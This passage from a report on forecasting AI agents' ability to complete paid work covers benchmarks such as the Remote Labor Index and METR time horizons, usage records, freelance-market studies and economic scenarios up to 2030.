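| Finding details in files | 24.0% on APEX-Agents in January 2026 | 68.6% in September 2026, on clearer tasks |
| Designing evaluations | "Clearly below the bar" in late 2025 | "Borderline above the bar" in November 2026 |

The first row gives a range because the overlap between corrupted files and incomplete work is unknown. Nobody has published a new count of faults for the stronger models, so the claim that these faults became rarer depends on the critic agent and the Center's July examples. The Center chose those examples to illustrate progress, and they cover only three projects.

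The hours a task would take a person matter less than the other possible causes of failure. Some deliverables did fail because they were long, such as the video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Video generators in 2025 typically made clips of only a few seconds, so the agent had to plan many clips, join them and check the result. The tool's limits and the lack of checking explain that failure better than the hours a person would have needed.

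In most of the failures, the agent didn't inspect its result the way a client would. If it could have caught the problem, as with an empty file, a better scaffold can fix this within months by forcing it to look again. Other checks are beyond the agent because it doesn't see, hear or operate the software well enough. A critic based on a similar model has the same problem, so progress on these depends mostly on better models. Judging a research plan is harder still, because neither the agent nor its critic can inspect an outcome that doesn't exist yet.

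If this explanation is right, then among projects that take people equally long, agents should do best on reports, data collection and charts made with code, and worst on interactive games and detailed 3D models. The gap should narrow as models' vision improves, even if the human hours stay the same. The index's owners could check both predictions. The Center's July update gives pass rates by project length but not by type of work, which would be more useful for forecasting which freelance jobs agents will complete next.

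## Records of AI in use and of demand for freelance work

AI companies and freelance marketplaces keep records of millions of conversations and contracts. These records reflect what people choose to give to AI and what clients still buy from freelancers, rather than tasks that researchers picked for a test. The records weren't designed to show whether an agent finished a job, so a forecaster has to work out what each one measures.

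### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The data come from Anthropic's chat product, whose users are mostly consumers, and from its API, which mostly businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude matches each anonymized conversation to an O*NET task, and Anthropic credits the conversation to the occupation that typically does that task.

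If a café owner asks Claude why two payroll totals differ, the conversation counts towards payroll clerks. Anthropic can't tell for certain what job a user has, but OpenAI can for some business customers, because their accounts state their role. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* sorts these customers' messages into generic work, work within the user's occupation and work that O*NET lists under another occupation. Heavy use of AI for an occupation's tasks may come from its workers or from people who would otherwise have paid them.

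OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts consumers' use of ChatGPT for work into 165 activities, such as developing marketing content, across nearly 100 countries. These categories are broader than O*NET's task statements, so they are more useful for comparing countries than for forecasting particular tasks.

Anthropic also separates automation, in which people delegate to Claude, from augmentation, in which they collaborate with it. A conversation counts as automated if it follows one of two patterns:

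- **Directive:** the user gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", and takes the result.
- **Feedback loop:** the user asks for something and then for changes, such as making an edited email more casual.

The term "automated" is looser than "end-to-end" because it includes feedback loops, in which a person still supervises the work by sending it back for changes. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that automation and augmentation were almost equally common in the January 2026 edition.

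That edition introduced measures that Anthropic (2026) calls "primitives". Claude answers fixed questions about each transcript, including how complex the task was, how long a person would have needed, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. Nobody times a person doing the work or asks the user's client or manager whether the result was good enough. If a user copies a formula into a spreadsheet and finds the next day that it is wrong, the transcript still looks like a success. Even the Center for AI Safety's automated judge, which could open the files, accepted far too much of the newer models' freelance work.

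People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, which affects any success rate based on conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude succeeds at 90% of report drafts and 30% of account reconciliations. Users learn this, so nine conversations in ten are about reports. The recorded success rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%. If an employer gave Claude equal numbers of both, the rate would be 60%. Users could also lower the recorded rate by trying harder work as models improve, so a flat rate over time can hide real progress.

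### Explanations, documents and delegated work

In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) classifies the main thing a person takes away from each conversation, which it calls an artifact. It found an artifact in 93% of conversations in Claude's chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. But an artifact can be much less than a deliverable, since someone who gets an explanation still has to do the job. The most common kinds were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), and about 35% of weekday conversations were personal. Among work conversations, 20% produced a document or report, 9% an explanation and 7% a draft email.

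Claude also rates how much it decided for itself, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Websites and presentations score high. Translations and calculations score low because the source text or the numbers largely determine the answer. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the coding agent, than in chat and Cowork. About a third of that difference comes from people asking for different things, and the rest from people leaving more of the decisions to Claude in the same kind of work.

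The difference is clearest for blog posts, which take 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation but a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's strongest models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remains when both run on Sonnet, a mid-range model. How much people delegate therefore depends on the product as well as the model. A rising share of delegated work could mean that models have improved, or only that more people have switched to a product built for delegation.

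People stay more involved when they use Claude for more valuable work. Anthropic compared the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in work conversations from the best-paid and worst-paid thirds of occupations. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns. The product of these ratios, 2.05, is close to the actual ratio of tokens used, 2.07. At least in chat and Cowork, people are not yet leaving the best-paid work entirely to Claude.

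Claude Code users are handing over more work to the agent. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing errors fell by nearly half, while people more often had the agent run code, analyze data or write documents from start to finish. Anthropic also estimated the tasks' value by comparing them with freelance job postings, and the typical value rose by about 25%. This is one of the few links between usage records and market prices, but it is an estimate of what similar work would cost, and no client paid that price for what the agent produced.

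### Observed, reported and rated exposure

Anthropic has also used its usage data to build a counterpart to the exposure ratings, which Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) call observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI*. It combines the 2023 ratings by Eloundou's team with records of which tasks people do with Claude, and counts automated uses more than collaborative ones. To get a figure for each occupation, Anthropic weights tasks by the time they take. It then weights occupations by employment to get a figure for each broad group.

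Observed exposure is 33% for computer and mathematical occupations, while the ratings put it at 94% for those occupations and at 90% for office and administrative ones. Observed exposure may be lower than the ratings because Claude can't do some of the rated tasks well enough, because workers haven't tried using it for them, or because they use ChatGPT or another product that Anthropic can't see. Observed exposure also can't be used to find work that the ratings missed, because it leaves out tasks that the ratings marked as unexposed.

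In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying users about what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage. These estimates are opinions, but they are closer to measuring unaided completion than either rated or observed exposure. Across occupations, they were higher than observed exposure and lower than the ratings. Anthropic suggests that they exceed observed exposure partly because not everyone in an occupation does all its tasks, and partly because the survey reaches people who use AI a lot. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment.

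Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. They most often said that AI lacks judgment and awareness of context. Respondents who delegated more to Claude gave higher estimates. Neither group is clearly the better judge, because the experienced workers probably know more about what the job requires and the heavy delegators know more about what Claude can do.

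Almost six in ten survey respondents expected AI to do a larger share of their tasks in 12 months, and over a third expected it to do most or nearly all of them. The expected increase was about the same in highly exposed occupations, such as software engineering, as in less exposed ones, such as construction management. That suggests people were applying a general belief about AI to their own jobs. Anthropic could ask the same people again in 2027, but it would be comparing two sets of opinions.

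### Instructions that people write for agents

A single prompt takes little commitment, so usage records can't show whether someone is trying AI out or using it habitually. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked for stronger evidence in "skills", files that tell an agent when and how to do a particular kind of work. Someone who writes a skill has decided that a task is worth handing over repeatedly. The researchers call this delegated exposure.

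The dataset started as about 3.8 million skill files that people had published on GitHub by July 2026. Filtering removed files that couldn't be retrieved, files with no instructions or only a very short description, files with non-English descriptions, and duplicates. A small OpenAI model also removed skills unrelated to work, leaving 887,568 skills.

A second program turned each description, and each of 17,951 O*NET task statements, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the numbers for a skill that checks time sheets against payroll records would be close to those for the payroll clerks' task of resolving discrepancies. The researchers averaged the scores over each occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, for 748 occupations. The resulting Agentic Adoption Index only ranks occupations against each other, so a score of 0.4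 would not mean that people had delegated 40% of the work.

To see what the index adds, they compared it with four older measures: Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, ratings of what reinforcement learning could master, the 2023 exposure ratings and observed exposure. They found that:

- The occupations with the highest scores differ sharply from those that Frey and Osborne considered most at risk.
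- The index is closer to the measures of what AI can technically do than to records of chatbot use.
- Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, scores rise with pay. Among those that require a master's degree or more, scores fall as pay rises.

The results were similar for skills from a separate marketplace run by Manus, which makes AI agents.

Lee and colleagues' explanation for the second finding is that writing instructions for an agent takes work, so people do it only where the technology is reliable, whereas anyone can try a chatbot on anything. That is plausible, but the method could produce the same result by itself, because the index and the capability ratings both start from the wording of O*NET's task statements. A statement that describes handling information on a computer will score high on both.

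The index also doesn't show who delegated the work. A programmer who publishes a skill for reviewing contracts raises the score for lawyers, even if no lawyer uses it. Lee and colleagues say that contributors are mostly technically skilled early adopters. Highly paid professionals may write just as many skills but keep them private, because the instructions contain their firm's methods or their clients' information. A published skill is evidence that someone wanted an agent to do a task, but not that the agent did it well.

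### A company where agents log most of the hours

Anthropic also studied how its own staff work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined personnel records with data on AI use and output. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that they also interviewed 17 employees. The company was studying itself, and it is a very unusual firm. It makes the agents, its staff get new models early, and one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything".

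By August 2026, agents that employees personally directed worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The figure excludes agents that run without anyone directing them. It counts an agent's hours equally whether or not the agent finishes anything.

The evidence on output is stronger. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. The adopters added much more code after they started using agents, and colleagues deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. Engineers chose when to adopt, a limitation stated in the study, so the keenest or most productive may have adopted first.

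People have become the bottleneck, much as the O-ring model would predict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. A model that worked twice as fast would therefore shorten a session by only 10%. Employees now use 22% of sessions to manage agents ("meta-work" in the study), up from 10%.

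Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. Hochstein (2026) gives the figures by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
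| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Across the non-technical departments, reading all the agent output would take about half the work week. On the same assumptions, 424 hours corresponds to about 8.5 million tokens a week for each person in engineering and research. Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of it consists of intermediate steps, but engineers can't be checking most of it closely. This weakens the evidence from code reversals, because colleagues reverse only the faults they find, and a subtle fault in unread code can remain for a long time.

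The study also reports that junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. The number of technical jobs still grew because the company tripled in size in a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the motives behind the study and its framing, because Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market within weeks. The company benefits if investors believe that agents do the work of junior engineers.

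The study is most useful to a forecaster as an early look at what happens when capable agents are cheap and everyone is willing to use them. Even under those conditions, people spend more of their time directing and checking the agents. Anthropic reported from an earlier survey of its staff, in August 2025, that 27% of the work employees did with Claude's help would not have happened otherwise. Agents can therefore be used for many hours without replacing work that anyone previously paid for.

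### Fewer contracts in exposed categories

Freelance marketplaces show what clients still pay people to do. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) collected every searchable freelancer profile on Upwork in March 2026. They kept the 49,610 people who listed a type of work and had started at least one contract in 2022. They then counted these people's contracts in each quarter from the start of 2021 to early 2026, for a total of 2.26 million.

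Each freelancer gets an exposure score from the 2023 ratings, using the strict version that counts only tasks a chatbot alone could speed up. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. Siddiq and Zhang divide the scores by 0.80, so that 1 means the most exposed category. They then use a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups changed after an event, here the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

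log(1 + contracts) = β₀ + ρE + λPost + θ(E × Post)

E is the freelancer's exposure, and Post is 1 from the last quarter of 2022 and 0 before. ρ captures the difference that already existed between exposed and unexposed freelancers, and λ captures changes that affected everyone, such as a weaker economy. θ is the extra change for the most exposed category compared with an unexposed one, such as audio production.

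They estimate θ at −0.0725, a fall of 7.0%, and at −0.1006, a fall of 9.6%, for the last four quarters. These percentages apply to one plus the number of contracts, which the researchers use because more than half of the quarterly counts are zero. For a freelancer who would otherwise have had two contracts in a quarter, the 7.0% estimate implies 3 × 0.93 − 1 = 1.79 contracts, about 10% fewer. The average freelancer has a scaled exposure of only about 0.3, so would lose far less.

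The design assumes that, without AI, exposed and unexposed categories would have moved in parallel. Other events could have made them diverge, for example if clients who hired writers and translators cut back more after the pandemic than clients who hired photographers. The sample also leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts, who may have lost the most work, and people who joined after 2022. If clients moved to those newcomers, total demand fell less than the estimate suggests. An earlier study that Siddiq and Zhang cite found that clients posted fewer automation-prone jobs after ChatGPT appeared, so newcomers probably don't explain the whole decline.

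Siddiq and Zhang mainly study how clients choose freelancers. Their model predicts each freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. To measure how much each kind matters, they fitted the model with all 16 combinations and averaged what each kind added.

| Change in the most exposed category, compared with an unexposed one | Since ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
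|---|---|---|
| Demand | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of description, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so the fall in the second row largely reflects the fall in demand. The rise in the price row is more informative, because price came to matter more while total demand fell. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may expect AI to make freelancers' work more similar in quality, and so see less reason to pay for a strong profile.

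On that account, people still deliver the work, but with AI's help and for less money. The timing also suggests that a fall in demand doesn't mean agents are completing the work unaided. In the year to March 2026, demand in the most exposed category was 9.6% lower, while the best agents completed about 4% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. These figures don't contradict each other, because the index leaves out most professional writing, which agents did better. But a client can also stop hiring a translator because a rough machine translation that the client then edits is good enough, even though no agent delivered work of the translator's standard.

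National statistics may not show a change of this size. Fortune (2026) reports that McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market as of July. Demand for freelance work can change sooner because every project is a new purchase, whereas a firm that needs less of an employee's work may still keep that person.

### Larger projects for people who work with AI

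In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of freelance work, also titled *Work at the Frontier*. They find that demand is shifting between kinds of work, that clients ask for AI in more fields, and that postings involving AI are for larger projects that combine a wider mix of tasks.

Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) compares AI-related Upwork postings with other postings for the same kind of work in the same month, using data up to April 2026. Fixed-price AI-related postings had budgets about 52% higher. The midpoint of the hourly rates that clients offered was only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. These figures come from different sets of contracts, so they can't be combined into one person's earnings, but they suggest that clients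 were mostly buying more work at about the same price per hour.

These associations don't show that AI made any project grow. A chatbot connected to a company's records is a larger project than a simple website, even if both are posted under web development. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the result.

Clients may also have stopped posting small jobs that they can now do with AI, which would leave the larger ones. That would explain both falling demand in exposed categories and growing budgets, and it would make automation rates harder to forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents can complete 40 of every 100 projects, and that clients take half of those 40 off the market to do themselves with AI. Demand has then fallen by 20%. Agents can complete 20 of the 80 projects still posted, so the automation rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, although the agents are no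 worse. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on the same 240 projects each time, so its score could keep rising while the share of newly posted projects that agents can finish rises much more slowly.

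## Turning task evidence into dated forecasts

A dated forecast for an occupation uses its task list to estimate the share of its work that agents will complete by a given year. This takes six steps, and there is less data for the later ones.

| Step | Data that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tasks | O*NET's task statements | Which tasks a typical project combines |
| 2. Weight them by time | Estimates built on O*NET's frequency ratings | Direct timings of people at work |
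| 3. Measure unaided success at a stated quality | MIT's graded text tasks, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index | Work with clients, colleagues or live systems |
| 4. Fit a trend | Six quarters of MIT results, one year of index scores | Repeated tests under an unchanged setup |
| 5. Combine the tasks | Economic models and some data from software | How often failures on one project coincide |
| 6. Add cost and adoption | Model prices, business surveys, usage records | What firms pay to check agents' work and fit agents to their needs |

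The main forecasts each cover only part of this list. MIT's researchers work on steps 3 and 4. Anthropic's economists assume answers to the early steps and calculate what follows from them. A forecast based on the Remote Labor Index can skip steps 1, 2 and 5, because each project already combines the tasks a client wanted.

Step 6 can change a forecast completely. Robots can already do most physical tasks, but Anthropic estimates that their cost could delay automation for decades. Cost holds back software agents less. Anthropic priced its newest models, released on November 9, 2026, below the previous versions, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

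### MIT's projection for text tasks

The July 2026 revision of MIT's study projects that by 2030 leading models will complete most text tasks at minimally sufficient quality, with success rates of 88% to 97%.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the log-odds of success on 90-minute tasks rose by 0.44, to 0.85, or about 0.35 a year. If they keep rising at that pace for another 4.4 years, they will reach 2.4 at the start of 2030, a success rate of 92%.

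In the April version, Mertens and colleagues projected 80% to 95% by 2029. The later range applies to a later year, which makes it look more optimistic. One more year of progress at the pace in their data, about 0.4 in log-odds, would turn 80–95% into 86–97%. The forecast barely changed, even though the researchers more than tripled the number of evaluations between versions.

The projection depends heavily on the quality standard. In the April data for a 100-minute task, the log-odds of success were 0.45 lower for average-quality work than for minimally sufficient work, and 1.5 lower for superior work. If all three log-odds rise by 0.35 a year, the success rate reaches 92% for average-quality work in spring 2031 and for superior work in early 2034. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years, so going from 90% to 99% success would take another eight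 to eleven years.

They called the April projection an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the pace of the previous two years, while limits on computing power, hardware or new algorithms could slow it. But in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. If progress on office tasks also doubled in speed from the start of 2027, the calculation above would give 97% in 2030 instead of 92%. METR's estimate covers only one company, however, and nobody has shown that text work in other occupations is speeding up as much.

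The forecast is also narrower than "most text tasks" suggests. The projected 88–97% applies only to tasks that passed GPT-4's screening, and it is a success rate for single tasks. If a project needed five of them and the results were independent, 92% success on each would mean finishing 66% of projects.

### Scenarios for the economy in 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, take the opposite approach. These economists at Anthropic choose values for what AI can do in 2030 and how widely people use it, then calculate the effect on output, wages and jobs. They count individual instances of each task, and the share of all instances done with AI is

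m × d

where m is the share of tasks that AI affects and d is the share of those tasks' instances for which people use it. Multiplying by ψ, the share of AI use in which the AI does the work outright, gives the share of work that AI takes over.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
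| All work done with AI (m × d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| AI use that is outright automation (ψ) | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| All work that AI takes over (m × d × ψ) | | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The 2026 figures are based on measurements. The 14% is Anthropic's observed exposure, averaged over all occupations. The 10% is the economists' judgment, based on a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. They chose a lower figure because firms that use AI do so for only a few tasks, and only some of the time.

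The 2030 figures are assumptions. The economists write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. For m, they used the range of the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou's team.

The scenarios can still be compared with measured progress. Korinek and colleagues assume that m follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 62.4%, the share of workers in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work. Relative to that ceiling, the log-odds of m rise by 0.14 a year in the modest scenario, 0.33 in the substantial one and 0.75 in the extreme one. The log-odds of success on MIT's text tasks rose by about 0.35 a year, close to the substantial scenario. The comparison is loose because m counts tasks for which people use AI, while MIT measured success on a test.

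In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek expects to learn in the next year or two how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

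Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the economists who reviewed the model disagreed about its range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

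Korinek's team also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and converted their answers into the model's inputs. The median values were 44% for m, 40% for d and 47% for ψ. The typical respondent therefore expects AI to be nearly as capable as in the extreme scenario, but to work alone slightly less often than in the modest one. Multiplied together, the medians imply that 8% of work will shift to AI by 2030, close to the 9% in the substantial scenario.

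Some of the survey's questions cover tasks that resemble end-to-end projects. Of the respondents, 24% said that AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a skilled professional, and 58% expected it to do so by 2030. For running a small online business with no employees, the figures were 19% and 52%. Views differ widely, with a quarter of respondents giving answers that put m at 20% or less and another quarter at 59% or more.

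In Anthropic's October 2026 survey, over half of its employees expected AI to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, since many of Anthropic's employees write software and few US workers do. Anthropic's employees are also better informed because they see new models early, but their employer benefits if its models succeed.

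### Extending the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index allows a more direct forecast, because its scores already measure finished projects. The usual way to extend a percentage is to convert it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In October 2025, the best agent passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%), for log-odds of ln(6/234) = −3.66. In early July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 38 (15.8%), for log-odds of ln(38/202) = −1.67. The log-odds rose by 1.99 in about eight months, or 0.25 a month. At that pace, the pass rate would reach 50%, where the log-odds are zero, after another 1.67/0.25 = 6.7 months, in late January 2027.

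The forecast depends heavily on the scale used to fit the scores. A straight line through the percentages rises by 1.7 points a month and doesn't reach 50% until March 2028. A doubling curve, by contrast, rises too fast. Hinchcliffe notes that the top score has doubled about every three months, but warns that a score with a maximum can't keep doing so. Two more doublings from the latest score of 41.3% would give 165%. A straight line in log-odds stays below 100%, with slow gains near 0% and 100% and faster ones in between.

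The two scores rest on only 6 and 38 successes, so sampling error makes the 50% date uncertain. If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work and the two scores are independent, the 95% range for that date runs from November 2026 to August 2027.

The forecast date also depends on the starting point. The table compares five starting points, each joined to Fable 5's score in early July. The two OpenAI rows use the release date in the model's name on the Scale Labs leaderboard as the starting date.

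| Starting point | Monthly rise in log-odds | 50% reached | Score implied for November 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2.5%, October 2025 | 0.25 | January 2027 | 34% |
| The same, if Manus had passed three more projects | 0.20 | March 2027 | 30% |
| The same, if the new setup had doubled Manus's score | 0.16 | May 2027 | 27% |
| GPT-5, 1.67%, August 2025 | 0.22 | February 2027 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, 2.5%, December 2025 | 0.29 | December 2026 | 38% |

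The third row allows for the new setup that the Center for AI Safety introduced between the two scores. If part of the gain came from this one-time change, the models improved more slowly than the scores suggest, and the line should be flatter. The size of the effect is unknown, so the doubling is only an illustration.

The last column can be checked against the 41.3% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, which is higher than any of the five lines predicted. The straight line through percentages would have given 23%. A new line from October 2025 to November 2026 rises by 0.27 a month and reaches 50% before the end of December 2026.

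This check is weaker than a real forecast because these lines were drawn after the November score came out. The result also depends on a single model. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, well below all five lines. A client limited to Opus 5.5 or its successors would wait until about April 2027 for 50%, if those models improved at 0.27 a month from November.

### Why the curve may bend

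The trend line reaches 90% in late August 2027 and 97% by the start of 2028. Those dates are much less reliable than the 50% date, because they depend on the remaining projects being similar to the ones agents have already completed. Agents may have finished the easiest projects first, and the rest may require skills they lack.

Suppose that 40% of the projects are beyond any agent for the next few years, so the score can't pass 60%. The forecast can then use the log-odds of p/0.6 instead of p. With the same two scores from October and July, the 50% date moves from late January to early May 2027, and the score never reaches 90%. Two early scores aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because both rise steeply at first.

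The curve could also bend upwards. The index's agents use general models, so they gain from any speed-up in AI research. Scaffolds can also improve between model releases, as happened in 2026. However, a larger budget or a critic can raise scores sharply at first, but expanding either one further may add little.

### Forecasts from synthetic benchmarks

Forecasters who use synthetic benchmarks have mostly relied on METR's time horizons for software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes how quickly one such forecast became outdated. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The best horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra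 forecast slightly more than the trend because progress seemed to be speeding up.

In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At least some of the time, the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. By March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

The revised forecast may be too high. In November, METR's new task set suggested a working week, or about 40 hours. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below 100 hours, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

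Cotra also doubts that the time horizon remains meaningful for such long tasks. People can often divide a month-long project among several workers, but not an hour of debugging. An agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by handing out pieces to other agents. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. By this reasoning, agents' ability to complete freelance projects could jump once they can handle the longest part that can't be divided.

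### From coding to all office work

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. The group has revised its dates several times:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted for 2025. They later raised this to 75%.
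- In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

By August, the group had stopped using time horizons as its main evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can lead to very different dates. The group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, with AI companies' revenue as a second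 method.

The November revision came mainly from METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, most of which METR attributed to AI's help with research. Lifland's team calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast.

The team then tried several methods. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The team's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems. The first method also forecasts from task data, but only for one company's work.

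The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Other researchers expect this to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

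Remote Labor Index scores in 2027 should help separate these views. If AI could do all white-collar work before 2028, agents should pass nearly every project by then, as the log-odds line also implies. A score that levelled off at 60% would be strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast, but a score of 97% would be weaker evidence against Erdil's, because the index leaves out physical work and work with clients and teams.

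### Which route has the better record

Benchmark forecasters have a record that others can check, and it contains errors in both directions.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A horizon of 8 hours might be reached by August 2025 | About 2¼ hours for GPT-5 | Too high |
| *AI 2027*'s numbers for 2025 | Progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace | Too high |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours by December | About a working week by November, on new tasks | Too low |
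| AI Futures Project, August 2026: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | 1.7-fold, from METR's estimate | Too low |

The first row comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), which describes very fast progress as a possibility supported by good arguments, not as the most likely outcome. Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. These forecasters expected too much for 2025, corrected for that, and then expected too little for 2026. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that people revise their forecasts to match the latest pace just before it changes.

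Forecasts based on work have much less of a track record. MIT's projection can't be judged until around 2030, and Korinek's scenarios make no prediction that could fail. Anson Ho of Epoch AI did make a forecast that can be compared with later results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) recounts that Ho tried to get AI to do his own work and it failed every task. He forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. By October 2026, the best models scored 65% on average on a larger set of Epoch's tasks. The forecast may therefore have been too cautious, but it is hard to grade because it didn't state how many tasks AI would complete. The 65% is also an average score on lists of requirements, not the share of tasks that the models finished.

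Comparing two models also tests how well benchmarks predict paid work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Hinchcliffe reports scores of about 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, with overlapping margins of error. Those scores alone would have led a forecaster to expect similar results on freelance work, but Fable 5.2 completed 99 of the 240 projects and GPT-6 Astra completed 50. That gap equals more than three months of progress on the trend line above.

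Anthropic published this comparison, which covers only one pair of models, so differences in effort or scaffold may explain some of the gap. On Epoch's own work tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. One test of real work can therefore be a poor guide to another, so a forecaster predicting performance on freelance projects needs past scores on freelance projects.
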